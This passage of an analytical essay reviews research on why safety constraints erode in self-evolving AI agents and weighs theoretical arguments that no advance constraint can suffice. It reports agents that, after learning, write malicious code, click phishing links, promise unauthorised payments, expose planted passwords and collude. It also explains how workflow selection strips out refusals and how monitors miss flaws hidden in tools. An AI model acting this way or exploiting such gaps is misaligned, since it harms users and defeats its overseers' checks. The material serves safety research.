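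Zhu and Han prove that this kind of repetition converges to a unique self-consistent decision if a change in one round's decision always leads to a smaller change in the next. This requirement is met when conditions respond weakly to the decision, and a wide safety margin helps. They also argue that a self-consistent decision exists even without this requirement, but their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each set of best decisions to be convex, and their stated assumptions don't ensure that. The gap doesn't affect the convergence result, where each best decision is unique.

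In practice, the engineers would know the conditions only from samples. Zhu and Han adapt a standard result about decisions chosen to satisfy the limit in every sampled case. If the decision is a single number and the problem is convex, 90 independent samples are enough for 99% confidence that the chance of breaching the limit is at most 5%. But the samples come from conditions under the current decision, and the new decision will change those conditions, so the 5% figure becomes reliable only as successive decisions get close together.

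Both theorems also assume that some decision always meets the constraint, so they don't cover the street that stays over its limit even with the app switched off. Zhu and Han illustrate the method with a filter for malicious prompts to a language model, where simulated attackers reword their prompts in response. The filter and the prompts stabilize together. As printed, however, the attackers' formula moves malicious prompts further onto the side that the filter blocks, so the example provides little evidence about real evasion.

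### Conditions that vary in any way at all

An older result makes no assumptions about how conditions change. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, study a repeated game between a decision-maker and "Nature", whose moves may follow any pattern. Each round brings a reward and a penalty, and the decision-maker must keep the average penalty within a limit in the long run. The benchmark is the best average reward that a fixed action or mixture of actions would have earned against the same moves while staying within the limit.

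Their counterexample has two actions for each side. Here it is with traffic labels, where the average penalty must not exceed zero:

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divert cars | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Hold back | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

Suppose there are 100 busy days and then 100 quiet days. The app could divert cars every day and end with an average reward of 1 and an average penalty of zero. But during the busy days, it can't know that quiet days will follow. If it stays within the limit throughout, it diverts cars on only 50 of the busy days, earns a total reward of zero over that period, and ends the 200 days with an average reward of 0.5. If it diverts cars more often and the busy days continue, it breaks the limit.

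Mannor and colleagues turn this into a proof. Busy days continue until the app has diverted on no more than three quarters of all days so far, and then quiet days follow until there have been as many quiet days as busy ones. The cycle then repeats. An app that respects the limit in the long run repeatedly falls at least one eighth short of the benchmark.

Mannor and colleagues also prove that, despite this theorem, some strategy can still keep the limit in the long run while reaching a lower benchmark. In the example, this benchmark is 1 minus the share of busy days, or 0.5 when half are busy. With a single constraint, no strategy can guarantee more. An unpredictable environment therefore reduces the reward that can be guaranteed within the limit. As with Zhu and Han, the guarantee holds only if every mixture of Nature's moves has some response that meets the limit. Otherwise, Nature can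 force a breach.

*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) avoids the negative result by comparing the learner only with plans that stay within budget over every stretch of K rounds. If K were 50, diverting every day would be excluded from the comparison because it breaks the limit during the busy spell.

The positive theorem covers an environment that the app changes, because it allows Nature to react to the app in any way. But the benchmark scores other actions as if Nature's moves would have stayed the same. Suppose a day is busy exactly when the app diverted cars the day before, and the app diverts on alternate days. Half the days are then busy, so the benchmark implies that diverting every day would have earned 1 within the limit. In fact, it would have made every day after the first busy and broken the limit.

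Self-caused change can also be easier to handle than the worst case. The proof assumes that busy days are timed to make the app choose wrongly, whereas drivers who respond to a route mostly do so in a regular way that a company can estimate. Results about arbitrary opponents are too pessimistic for a town where drivers behave this way, and their benchmark measures the wrong thing.

### Rules that hold whatever the system learns

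The obstacle Mannor and colleagues describe disappears if the penalty depends only on the decision-maker's own actions. The app can then work out the penalty of any plan in advance and match the benchmark however the drivers behave. This is a reason to prefer limits on what a system does or can reach over limits on how the world responds.

The council could, for example, have left the supermarket car park and all but five residential streets off the router's map. With the cap of 200 on each of those five streets, the total could not exceed 1,000 even if drivers became willing to use 40 streets, because the app could not send them to the others. Listing what is permitted rules out new actions by default, so the council would not have to anticipate each one it needed to prohibit.

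A bollard across School Lane is an even stronger limit. It doesn't rely on a measurement or threshold that could go out of date. It stops both the drivers who follow the app and those who already know the short cut, whom a change to the map would not stop. But it also blocks ambulances and sends the traffic to the next street. Limits on reach keep working when conditions change because they are blunt, and for the same reason they block some useful actions along with the harmful ones.

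They also have to stay outside the learner's influence. Jackson and colleagues observe that the model can learn to exploit every connection between parts of Cursor's system, from data collection to reward. If the company redrew the router's map each month from the routes drivers accepted, the permitted list would grow just as the number of usable streets did.

Lucas gives a different reason to keep some rules fixed. He thought forecasters can predict people's responses only when both groups agree on what the policy is, so economists can compare announced rules but can't evaluate a series of arbitrary decisions. A cap that stays the same for years gives a council time to measure how drivers respond to it. The argument is weaker when the app changes every night, because drivers respond to the app as well as to the cap.

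Limits on what a system can reach work well when it acts through a few channels, such as a map, a valve or a bank account. A chatbot's harmful and useful outputs are both text, so these limits can't block one without blocking the other. Developers therefore also train restraint into the model's weights, where later training can weaken it.

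## How continued learning weakens safety training

A chatbot usually refuses to write malware because its developer trained it on harmful requests and suitable refusals. This tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, so later learning can change it.

This is a particular concern for *self-evolving agents*, AI agents that keep changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested these four routes separately. Only weight updates can overwrite the trained disposition, but notes stored in memory can outweigh it, and a tool or workflow can bypass it.

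### Weight updates on self-made data

In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues ran it for 200 steps on two small Qwen2.5 models. Every ten steps, they measured how often the models responded safely to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The rate drifted down over the run, although the self-made problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The training probably failed to maintain refusals because the problems gave the models nothing to refuse, much as models that train on their own text lose rare words.

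One of the two was a base model, which hasn't had the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones, so its decline is weak evidence about safety training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) has more direct evidence from three instruction-trained models, one each from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Their refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training, both with Absolute-Zero and with a second method, and settled at 70–75%. The paper predicts further losses with longer training, but the levelling off doesn't support that prediction.

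Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks built from its own recent failures. In their examples, the original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing links. After self-training, it carried out the instructions and clicked the links.

### Notes from harmless work

Agents with frozen weights can still learn by reading relevant notes from past tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models notes that came only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful tasks from three benchmarks. With the notes, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose for every model on every benchmark, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

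To check whether longer prompts alone could explain this, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. For five of the models, the table shows how many of 100 harmful browser tasks each carried out when the agent kept adding notes as it worked.

| | No notes | Notes | Extra instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
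| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The control is imperfect because GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions and could add clarifications and constraints, which may have made the agents more careful. On the household tasks, Claude carried out 26.8% of harmful tasks with the extra instructions and 30.1% without them. Still, length alone probably didn't cause the increases in the table.

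Notes that are harmless in themselves can make an agent less safe. One of the household requests is to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The agent's notes for this request contain advice to concentrate on the objects the task needs, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about unnecessary steps. This is sensible advice about how to complete a task, but none of it concerns whether the agent should do the task at all. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time.

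Zhao and colleagues had three people examine the cases in which notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved general procedures, or actions that are fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the notes mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent then completed a harmful task it would otherwise have failed, so part of the measured loss of safety comes from greater competence.

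Shao and colleagues found a much larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After the agent worked through a set of programming tasks three times and distilled strategies from them, its refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its rate of successful harmful responses rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

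Memory can also change behaviour suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent stayed about as safe as it was at the start until between rounds 50 and 60. It then granted an unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings. After that, it gave unsafe responses much more often. The timing is rough because each test used only ten queries, but an inspector who tested the agent at round 50 would have seen no decline in safety that warned of the change.

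Memory can cause failures without weakening an assistant's refusals. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that had handled emails about two employees' severance payments, one of £15,000 and one of £25,000. It stored a summary giving this range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised. The researchers tested eight memory designs by saving copies of each memory at different ages and running the same requests with each copy. Violations that they could trace to memory generally became more common as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, these violations reached 30–50% of requests with designs that searched widely through old material, but mostly stayed at 10–20% with a design that kept only recent messages. The requests had all caused a violation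 in a pilot, so these rates greatly overstate how often an ordinary request would go wrong.

Stored preferences can spread to unrelated tasks in the same way. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories of a user with a trait such as impatience or a keenness to save money, then set tasks where that trait shouldn't matter. The agents chose worse tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Repeated summarising can make this worse because it can change how strong a stored preference appears, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates.

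### When experience rewards the breach

The notes in Zhao and colleagues' experiments recorded how to finish tasks. An agent's memory can also record which actions earned reward, and the agent may then learn that it gets less reward when it behaves as it was trained to. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in its title for a shift from behaviour learned in training to behaviour learned from recent rewards.

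The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool on maths problems. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 from the model's reward, and reasoning without it subtracted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. To make up for the extra 0.5 penalty, the tool must raise the chance of a correct answer by about 42 percentage points on an easy problem, but only 10 on a hard one. An agent that sees only easy problems can reasonably learn to skip the tool.

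The agents carried this conclusion over to hard problems. After five easy problems, a version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool on 17% of hard ones, down from 57%. Its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%, while the model without the special training scored 50%. The agent's weights didn't change, because it learned only from a record of past rewards in its prompt. Accuracy didn't fall steadily, however. In a version trained by another method, it rose from 43% to 52% and then fell to 45% in consecutive rounds.

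Han and colleagues then put eight agents in a game where each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%; otherwise, it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept their capital unchanged, so colluding was profitable on average when it had more than a 50% chance of success. When four colluders were enough, training had cut the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate climbed again over three rounds as agents saw others succeed. When six or eight were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to nearly zero.

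Experience can also reinforce training if the environment punishes violations. In a six-round bargaining experiment, agents trained to stick to an assigned side kept doing so, while untrained agents strayed more and more. The results are evidence that trained restraint weakens when the environment rewards violations, but not that learning always weakens it.

### Tools and workflows that get around the training

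An agent that writes a small program for one job can save it as a tool for later ones. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, in which the first was harmless and the second had a hidden danger. In one pair, the agent unpacks an ordinary archive, then one that may contain a file whose path leads outside the chosen folder. A tool that doesn't check paths could then overwrite system files. Agents built on eight leading models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the saved tool was faulty or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. We can't tell from these figures whether reuse made matters worse, because they don't include a comparison with agents that write new code for the second task.

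Changing how a system arranges its model calls can weaken safety training even if the model stays the same. AFlow searches for the arrangement of calls that scores best on a task. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. The workflow began with one call to Qwen2.5-72B and ended with three separate attempts and a step that picked the best. The system's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

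The selection step favored detailed answers, and refusals contain little detail. Suppose each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, and the selection step always picks an attempt that complied over one that refused. The system then refuses only if all three attempts do, which happens 4.8% of the time, close to the observed 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be independent. But the calculation shows how an ordinary-looking change can remove most refusals from a model whose weights and memory haven't changed.

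### Telling drift from chance

An agent may behave worse in June than in January because it has drifted, because its requests have become harder, or by chance. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on an Enron employee's mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. As the emails grew more numerous and more sensitive, violations accumulated for both an agent with memory and one without. The researchers therefore compared saved memories on identical requests.

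Zhao and colleagues' longest run took one model, Qwen3-32B, through more than 800 steps of harmless work. The share of harmful web tasks it carried out rose from about 52% to over 55%. If each test used all 657 tasks in that part of the benchmark, the rise amounts to about 20 tasks, and two tests of an unchanged agent could differ by about that much by chance. The rate stayed high for the rest of the run, which makes chance less likely, but the effect is small. The 21 comparisons across seven models and three benchmarks are stronger evidence, because the change was in the same direction in all of them.

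*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tries to establish the cause of individual failures. It tests personal assistant agents that have access to a fictional user's records. Each agent does five tasks and may rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools as it works. The researchers then stop the learning and give the agent five safety tests. An otherwise identical agent that never learned takes the same tests. If only the learner fails, a judge model scores whether the failure traces back to something the learner had stored.

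The learners failed 316 of 720 tests and the twins failed none, but the twins' result is largely due to how the tests were selected. An automated search had rewritten the tasks, up to five times each, to find cases in which the learner failed and the twin stayed safe. Across all the versions the search tried, which is a fairer comparison, the learners failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the twins failed 833 (24%).

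In 514 of those attempts only the learner failed, and in 242 only the twin did. If learning never prevented a failure, the 242 happened by chance, and chance should also account for about as many of the 514, or nearly half. Even this count is biased towards the hypothesis, because each rewrite aimed to make the learner fail. Kimi K2.5 also acted as judge, rewrote the tasks and was one of the three models tested.

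Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison attributes a failure to learning as a whole. To attribute it to a particular note or tool, they would need a copy of the agent that differs only in that item. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes such a comparison for memories, by running an agent with and without a given memory and checking whether its next action and the final outcome change.

It is also unclear how far these rates apply outside the laboratory. Most of the tests contain only harmful or risky requests, language models judge many of the answers, and the learning lasts a few rounds or a few hundred steps. A deployed agent might rarely receive such requests, but it could keep learning for years.

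### Remedies and how far they restored safety

The simplest remedies are instructions. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references and make their own decisions, and added an instruction to AFlow's selection step to pay attention to safety. They also tried the memory instruction on customer-facing agents given invented histories in which a shortcut had always earned good ratings.

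| | Before learning | After learning | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding agent with memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| AFlow workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with invented histories: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

Each instruction recovered only about a quarter of the loss. For Absolute-Zero, a round of safety training after self-training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

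Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into an agent's experience and varied what its notes recorded about them. When the notes recorded only how the agent had carried out the tasks, it became steadily less safe. When they included refusals, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse some of them. Notes seem to make an agent more likely to repeat the behaviour they record, even where it is inappropriate.

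A monitor can check for danger each time the agent uses its memory, without changing the memory itself. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% and 98% of violations in the two simulated offices, but the reported scores imply that roughly half of its alarms were false. Das and colleagues' monitor checks the agent's written reasoning. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools, where the reasoning can look harmless because the flaw is in the code. For example, one agent had written a tool that hid private details only when asked to.

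There is little evidence on how long these protections last. Storing refusals limited the damage throughout Zhao and colleagues' web runs, which included 106 harmless tasks. Shao and colleagues applied their safety training after self-training had ended. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that most work focuses on blocking bad updates or actions, and that few studies test a repaired agent once it starts learning again. They also found little work on repairing what an agent has derived from a bad item. Deleting a harmful note isn't enough if the agent has already summarised it elsewhere or built a tool from it.

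### What products did in 2026

According to Chen and colleagues, the weights of deployed language models typically stay fixed while the models serve new users. Cursor's coding models are an exception, but they learn from users' reactions, so the results on tasks that models create for themselves don't directly apply to them.

Learning through memory and saved skills had gone further. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) classify two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes, as self-evolving. By their definition, a self-evolving agent decides for itself when and what to change, uses feedback to guide the changes, and keeps them after a session ends. They count ChatGPT as static and exclude agents that simply store everything. Their examples of agents that redesign their own workflow, such as AFlow, are research systems.

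OpenClaw has access to its user's files, command line and outside services, and keeps its memory in plain text files that it reads and writes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested this memory and that of a similar platform, SecLaw. They planted dummy passwords, gave the agent a saved note describing a workflow that would expose them, and then added as many as 20,000 tokens of routine developer work. Exposures became more common as the memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the danger. The test used only 20 requests, and GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two requests) on OpenClaw and 30% (six requests) on SecLaw.

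A user can open OpenClaw's memory and delete a bad note, but can't edit a model's changed weights this way. A company that has kept the old version can restore it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. According to a claimed theorem about isolated societies of agents, safety must erode if learning continues indefinitely. Experiments of this length can't settle whether that is true.

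## Arguments that no set of advance constraints can suffice

Showing that every constraint must fail takes a general argument, because an experiment can only show that a particular constraint failed. People have offered at least five such arguments. Some show only that we can't be certain a system is safe, while others, if they worked, would show that it can't be safe at all.

### Too few responses

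The oldest argument comes from cybernetics. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, held that "only variety can destroy variety", where variety is the number of distinct states something can be in. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online reference entry, explains why. A regulator tries to hold an outcome steady against disturbances. If it responds the same way to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes, so it needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

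If V is the logarithm of the number of states, D the disturbances, R the regulator's responses and E the outcomes, then

$$V(E)\ \ge\ V(D) - V(R) - K$$

where K stands for buffering, the variety that something passive removes without any response from the regulator.

Suppose the town has five short-cut streets, each either clear or jammed. There are then 32 possible traffic patterns, or 5 bits of variety. A council with four plans for its traffic lights has 2 bits, so at least 3 bits of variety remain in the outcomes, which means at least eight different outcomes. If a bypass keeps one of the streets permanently clear, K is 1 bit and the minimum falls to four outcomes. If drivers start using 40 streets, the number of patterns rises from 32 to over a trillion.

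This becomes an argument against advance constraints only if we also assume that a fixed constraint has a fixed stock of responses and that a learner keeps causing disturbances its designers never listed. The disturbances then eventually outnumber the responses. Several papers apply the law to AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites an argument that a one-time audit has too little variety to be the only oversight for a fleet of agents that choose their own paths. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) adds that a regulator also fails if corrective information reaches it too slowly, however good its responses are. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts only what a system will do, not everything it can do. On that view, a council that owns 32 signal plans but only ever uses four has a variety of four.

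The premise about a fixed stock of responses is weak. At launch, the council could write a single rule that turns the entrance light red on any street, present or future, when that street jams. With 40 streets, this rule can produce over a trillion combinations of lights. The law concerns how many responses a regulator has, regardless of when they were written.

A regulator can also manage with few responses if it faces fewer disturbances or if fewer differences in outcome matter. Leaving streets off the router's map removes disturbances. A fuse has two states, yet it protects a circuit from many different faults because it only has to distinguish excessive current from acceptable current. The drawback is that the household loses power when the fuse blows. Nobody has an equally simple test for whether text is harmful.

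Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, list the law of requisite variety as proven under perfect information and infinite speed. Real regulators have neither, so enough variety doesn't guarantee success. *The CASE Framework* gives a related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby in its usual form, that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem concerns only the simplest of the optimal regulators. A regulator can be good enough without being optimal, as a fuse is, even though it contains no model of the appliances it protects against.

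### Programs that no checker can judge

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend this result from stopping to harm. They imagine a checker that takes any program and input and always answers correctly whether running it will harm people. Their proof then goes as follows:

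1. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise never gets that far.
3. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
4. Turing proved that no procedure can reveal this in every case, so the checker can't exist.

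Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person, by assuming that it can run any program with the state of the world as input. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, is more general and covers every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

A better checker would not help. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that contains a copy of its own checker, runs that copy on its own code, and then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts.

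The best reply is that engineers don't have to judge every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends, whose behavior anyone can predict. Likewise, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

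Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted in this way. CSER replies that these problems aren't arbitrary either, and that engineers could in principle build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. The theorem can't settle this disagreement, which is about engineering. CSER also concedes that a program's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice, even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

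The theorem also sets a very demanding standard for containment, requiring the control system to block every harmful program and allow all others. A guard that admits only programs proven safe fails this standard because it blocks many harmless ones. But if the proofs are sound and the definition of harm is right, it never admits a harmful program. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that even the best possible checker has an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. A cautious guard can confine those errors to blocking harmless programs.

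Melo and colleagues show how to build systems that such a guard could admit. Designers start with a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Alternatively, they can check a network after it is built. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, so they could in principle test every input. There are too many inputs to do this in practice, because an input of only 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

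A less demanding method is to filter outputs. A fixed function, the judge, examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system then satisfies the judge whatever the model inside has learned, so the constraint still holds after retraining. But somebody has to write a judge that captures what people want. The guarantee also fails when the model runs in a loop, as in an AI agent. The judge approves outputs one at a time, and nobody has defined what would make a long series of approved steps acceptable. An agent that never finishes may also never produce a final result to judge. Melo and colleagues address this last problem with a counter that forces the system to stop after a set number of steps.

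Undecidability does not depend on learning or changing conditions. It applies equally to a program that never changes, and a company that used a mechanical checker to help rewrite its rules every week would meet the same limit each time. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer revised constraints to fixed ones.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that deductive results like this one rule out only 100% guarantees. They take a similar view of Yampolskiy's own proof that people can't safely control a superior intelligence. The proof relies on self-referential commands, such as "disobey this order", which nothing can obey, and it would equally prove that nobody can control another person or themselves.

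### The comparison with cities and ecosystems

In 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued from experience, not proof, that attempts to control *complex adaptive systems* often backfire. These systems consist of many parts that adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Highways built to relieve a city's congestion can attract so many new drivers that congestion gets worse. A predator introduced to a park to reduce an invasive species may also eat native animals. During parts of the Covid-19 pandemic, people became less careful when cases fell and more careful when they rose, so each case kept causing about one more, and many policies had surprisingly little effect.

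Steinhardt gives two reasons for this. First, the parts keep responding to each other, so a small intervention can have a large effect or none. Second, the behaviour of the whole doesn't follow in any simple way from that of the parts, so engineers can't trace a failure to one faulty component. He argues that deep neural networks have both features, and that engineers' usual methods, such as separate modules and backup components, are therefore not enough to make them safe.

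This conclusion falls well short of showing that advance constraints cannot suffice, and Steinhardt goes on to propose design principles. An argument against all advance constraints would also need the premise that designers can never foresee how the system will adapt to any constraint they choose.

One critic objected that most of the examples describe a single attempt, whereas park managers who have seen what one predator does know more when they choose the next measure. The critic also suspected that the argument was circular. If people call a system complex partly because they find it hard to understand, it is unsurprising that complex systems are hard to control.

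Repeated attempts help in the traffic app's town, where two mornings of data were enough to find the correct forecast. They help less if failures can't be observed, as when a bank turns away applicants who would have repaid, or if the first failure does permanent damage. A park can use what it learned from its first attempt only if it is free to change its plan, so this reply supports constraints that people revise but gives little support to fixed ones, which is a partial concession to Steinhardt.

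The analogy is also incomplete. Drivers, animals and firms adapt in pursuit of their aims, whereas artificial neurons don't. Steinhardt acknowledges this difference but speculates that groups of neurons might still come to act like agents within a network, as he believes compulsions do in a human brain. His stronger point is that networks interact with people, who do adapt, and that the network and its users together form a complex adaptive system. Cursor and OpenAI have both had trouble with that larger system.

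Even so, some constraints work on complex adaptive systems. Steinhardt gives traffic as an example of such a system, and a bollard keeps cars off School Lane.

### Machinery that maintains itself

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a much stronger claim. Their argument, which they call *substrate-needs convergence*, concerns machinery that keeps learning and can make and maintain all its own parts without people. Nothing like this exists today, but Ellen's definition would include a fully automated economy. The argument has five steps:

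1. To stay safe, the machinery has to detect its effects on the world, model them, compare them with some standard and correct them.
2. Each of these operations is incomplete. Sensors miss most effects, a model inside the machinery is simpler than the world around it, and correction takes time. Some effects therefore go uncorrected.
3. Some of those effects happen to help the components that caused them to last longer or to be copied more often. Such components become more common, although nobody intended this.
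4. Machine parts and people need different conditions. Making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, for example, while human bodies need water, oxygen and roughly room temperature.
5. Over time, the machinery therefore changes the planet to suit its parts, until people can't survive on it.

Ellen distinguishes the weaker conclusion that nobody can ever validly guarantee that the chance of human extinction stays below some acceptable level from the stronger conclusion that this chance approaches certainty. Landry estimates that the process would destroy the world's ecosystems in less than 500 years. Ellen expects it to be fast partly because machines can copy code and produce new parts quickly, but these reasons don't yield a specific number of years.

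Critics ask why a sufficiently able system couldn't detect this selection and counter it. An AI with the goal of keeping people alive would have a reason to look for such drift. It could also use many independent safeguards that would all have to fail at once. One critic compared this with the protection of cows in India, which a culture has maintained for many generations despite forgoing material gain. He thought success would depend on the system and its world, and that it would be easy to construct simple worlds in which control succeeds.

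Ellen answers that intelligence doesn't close the gap, because a more capable system has more components, which produce more effects to track and give selection more material to act on. He adds that safeguards select for the variants they fail to detect. He also rejects the comparison with India, partly because cows and people evolved to need similar conditions, and partly because restraint among machines would have to be almost universal.

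Suppose one variant of a component spreads 1% faster than the others in each generation. If nobody detects it, its share doubles in about 70 generations while it is still rare. If checks remove 2% of its copies in each generation, its share halves in about 68 generations. Selection alone therefore does not make constraints insufficient, and the argument holds only if harmful variants spread faster than checks can ever remove them.

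Ellen's second step doesn't establish that such variants exist, because it shows only that some effects escape control, not that lethal ones do. As with the fuse, a safeguard doesn't need to track every cause if it can measure the result. The system could monitor the air, the water and people's health, and the more a change threatened people's lives, the easier it would be to detect. Ellen objects that people depend on countless conditions besides the obvious ones, and a response could come too late if the damage were slow to appear and impossible to reverse. But this only makes failure possible, and Ellen claims that it is unavoidable. He asks his critics to show that the harmful selection is simple enough to model, but since he is claiming an impossibility, he would have to show that it isn't.

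### The self-evolution trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) claims to give such a proof for a different kind of system. It argues that a society of AI agents can't keep improving itself in complete isolation from people without its safety declining.

They represent perfect safety by a probability distribution π\*, which gives every possible text the weight it should have by human standards. Nobody can write π\* down, but the proof only needs it to exist. The agents' actual output in round t has the distribution $P_t$. The distance from safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

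$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\,\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions match and becomes large when the agents rarely produce texts to which π\* gives substantial weight.

In each round, the agents generate N texts, possibly filter them by a rule that depends only on their current state, and retrain on what remains. The system is isolated if its next state depends on its current state and on chance, with no further input from π\*. The proof combines four claims:

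1. By the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory, the agents' state can never gain information about π\* from one round to the next.
2. A kind of text with probability p is missing from all N samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is about 1/N, this happens in roughly 37% of rounds.
3. If neither a kind of text nor anything similar appears in the samples, its expected probability in the next round is at most (1 − η) times its current probability, plus a remainder, where η is between 0 and 1.
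4. The agents therefore gradually lose rare but safe kinds of text. Either unsafe text takes their place or the agents concentrate on fewer kinds of safe text. The divergence grows in both cases.

The data processing inequality doesn't imply the decline. It implies only that information doesn't increase, and a system that copies itself exactly loses none. Information about safety also doesn't guarantee safe behavior. An agent that always did the opposite of what π\* prescribes would carry as much information about π\* as an agent that followed it. And if π\* is a single fixed distribution, as the paper defines it, there is no uncertainty about it to reduce, so the information is zero in every round and the inequality holds trivially.

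The decline comes from the third claim, which Wang and colleagues assume without proving. The claim is plausible for a network that forgets what it is no longer trained on, but it gives a decline only if the remainder is small enough, and it covers only the rounds in which the text is missing. In the earlier example of a word in 1% of sentences, the word's share averages about 1.6% after the rounds it survives, which exactly offsets the rounds in which it disappears. Its share therefore doesn't fall on average, but such a word usually vanishes in the end because it never returns once lost. A language model, however, might recover a lost phrase from related ones.

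The theorem also assumes that the agents already produce some safe kind of text far too rarely. This kind of text has substantial weight in π\*, but its probability in the agents' output is only about 1/N. If its weight in π\* is 5% and the agents generate 10,000 texts a round, that probability is 500 times too low. The theorem describes what happens from that point, but doesn't prove that every isolated system reaches it. In the paper's formal corollary, which is worded more carefully than its abstract, the claim is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

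Finally, the divergence is a poor measure of danger. Suppose π\* gives equal weight to two safe replies and almost none to anything else. Agents that give one of these replies 90% of the time and the other 10% have a divergence of about 0.51. Agents that give each safe reply 45% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time have a divergence of about 0.11. By this measure, the first agents are almost five times as far from safety as the second, even though the first give only safe replies.

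### A frozen filter inside the loop

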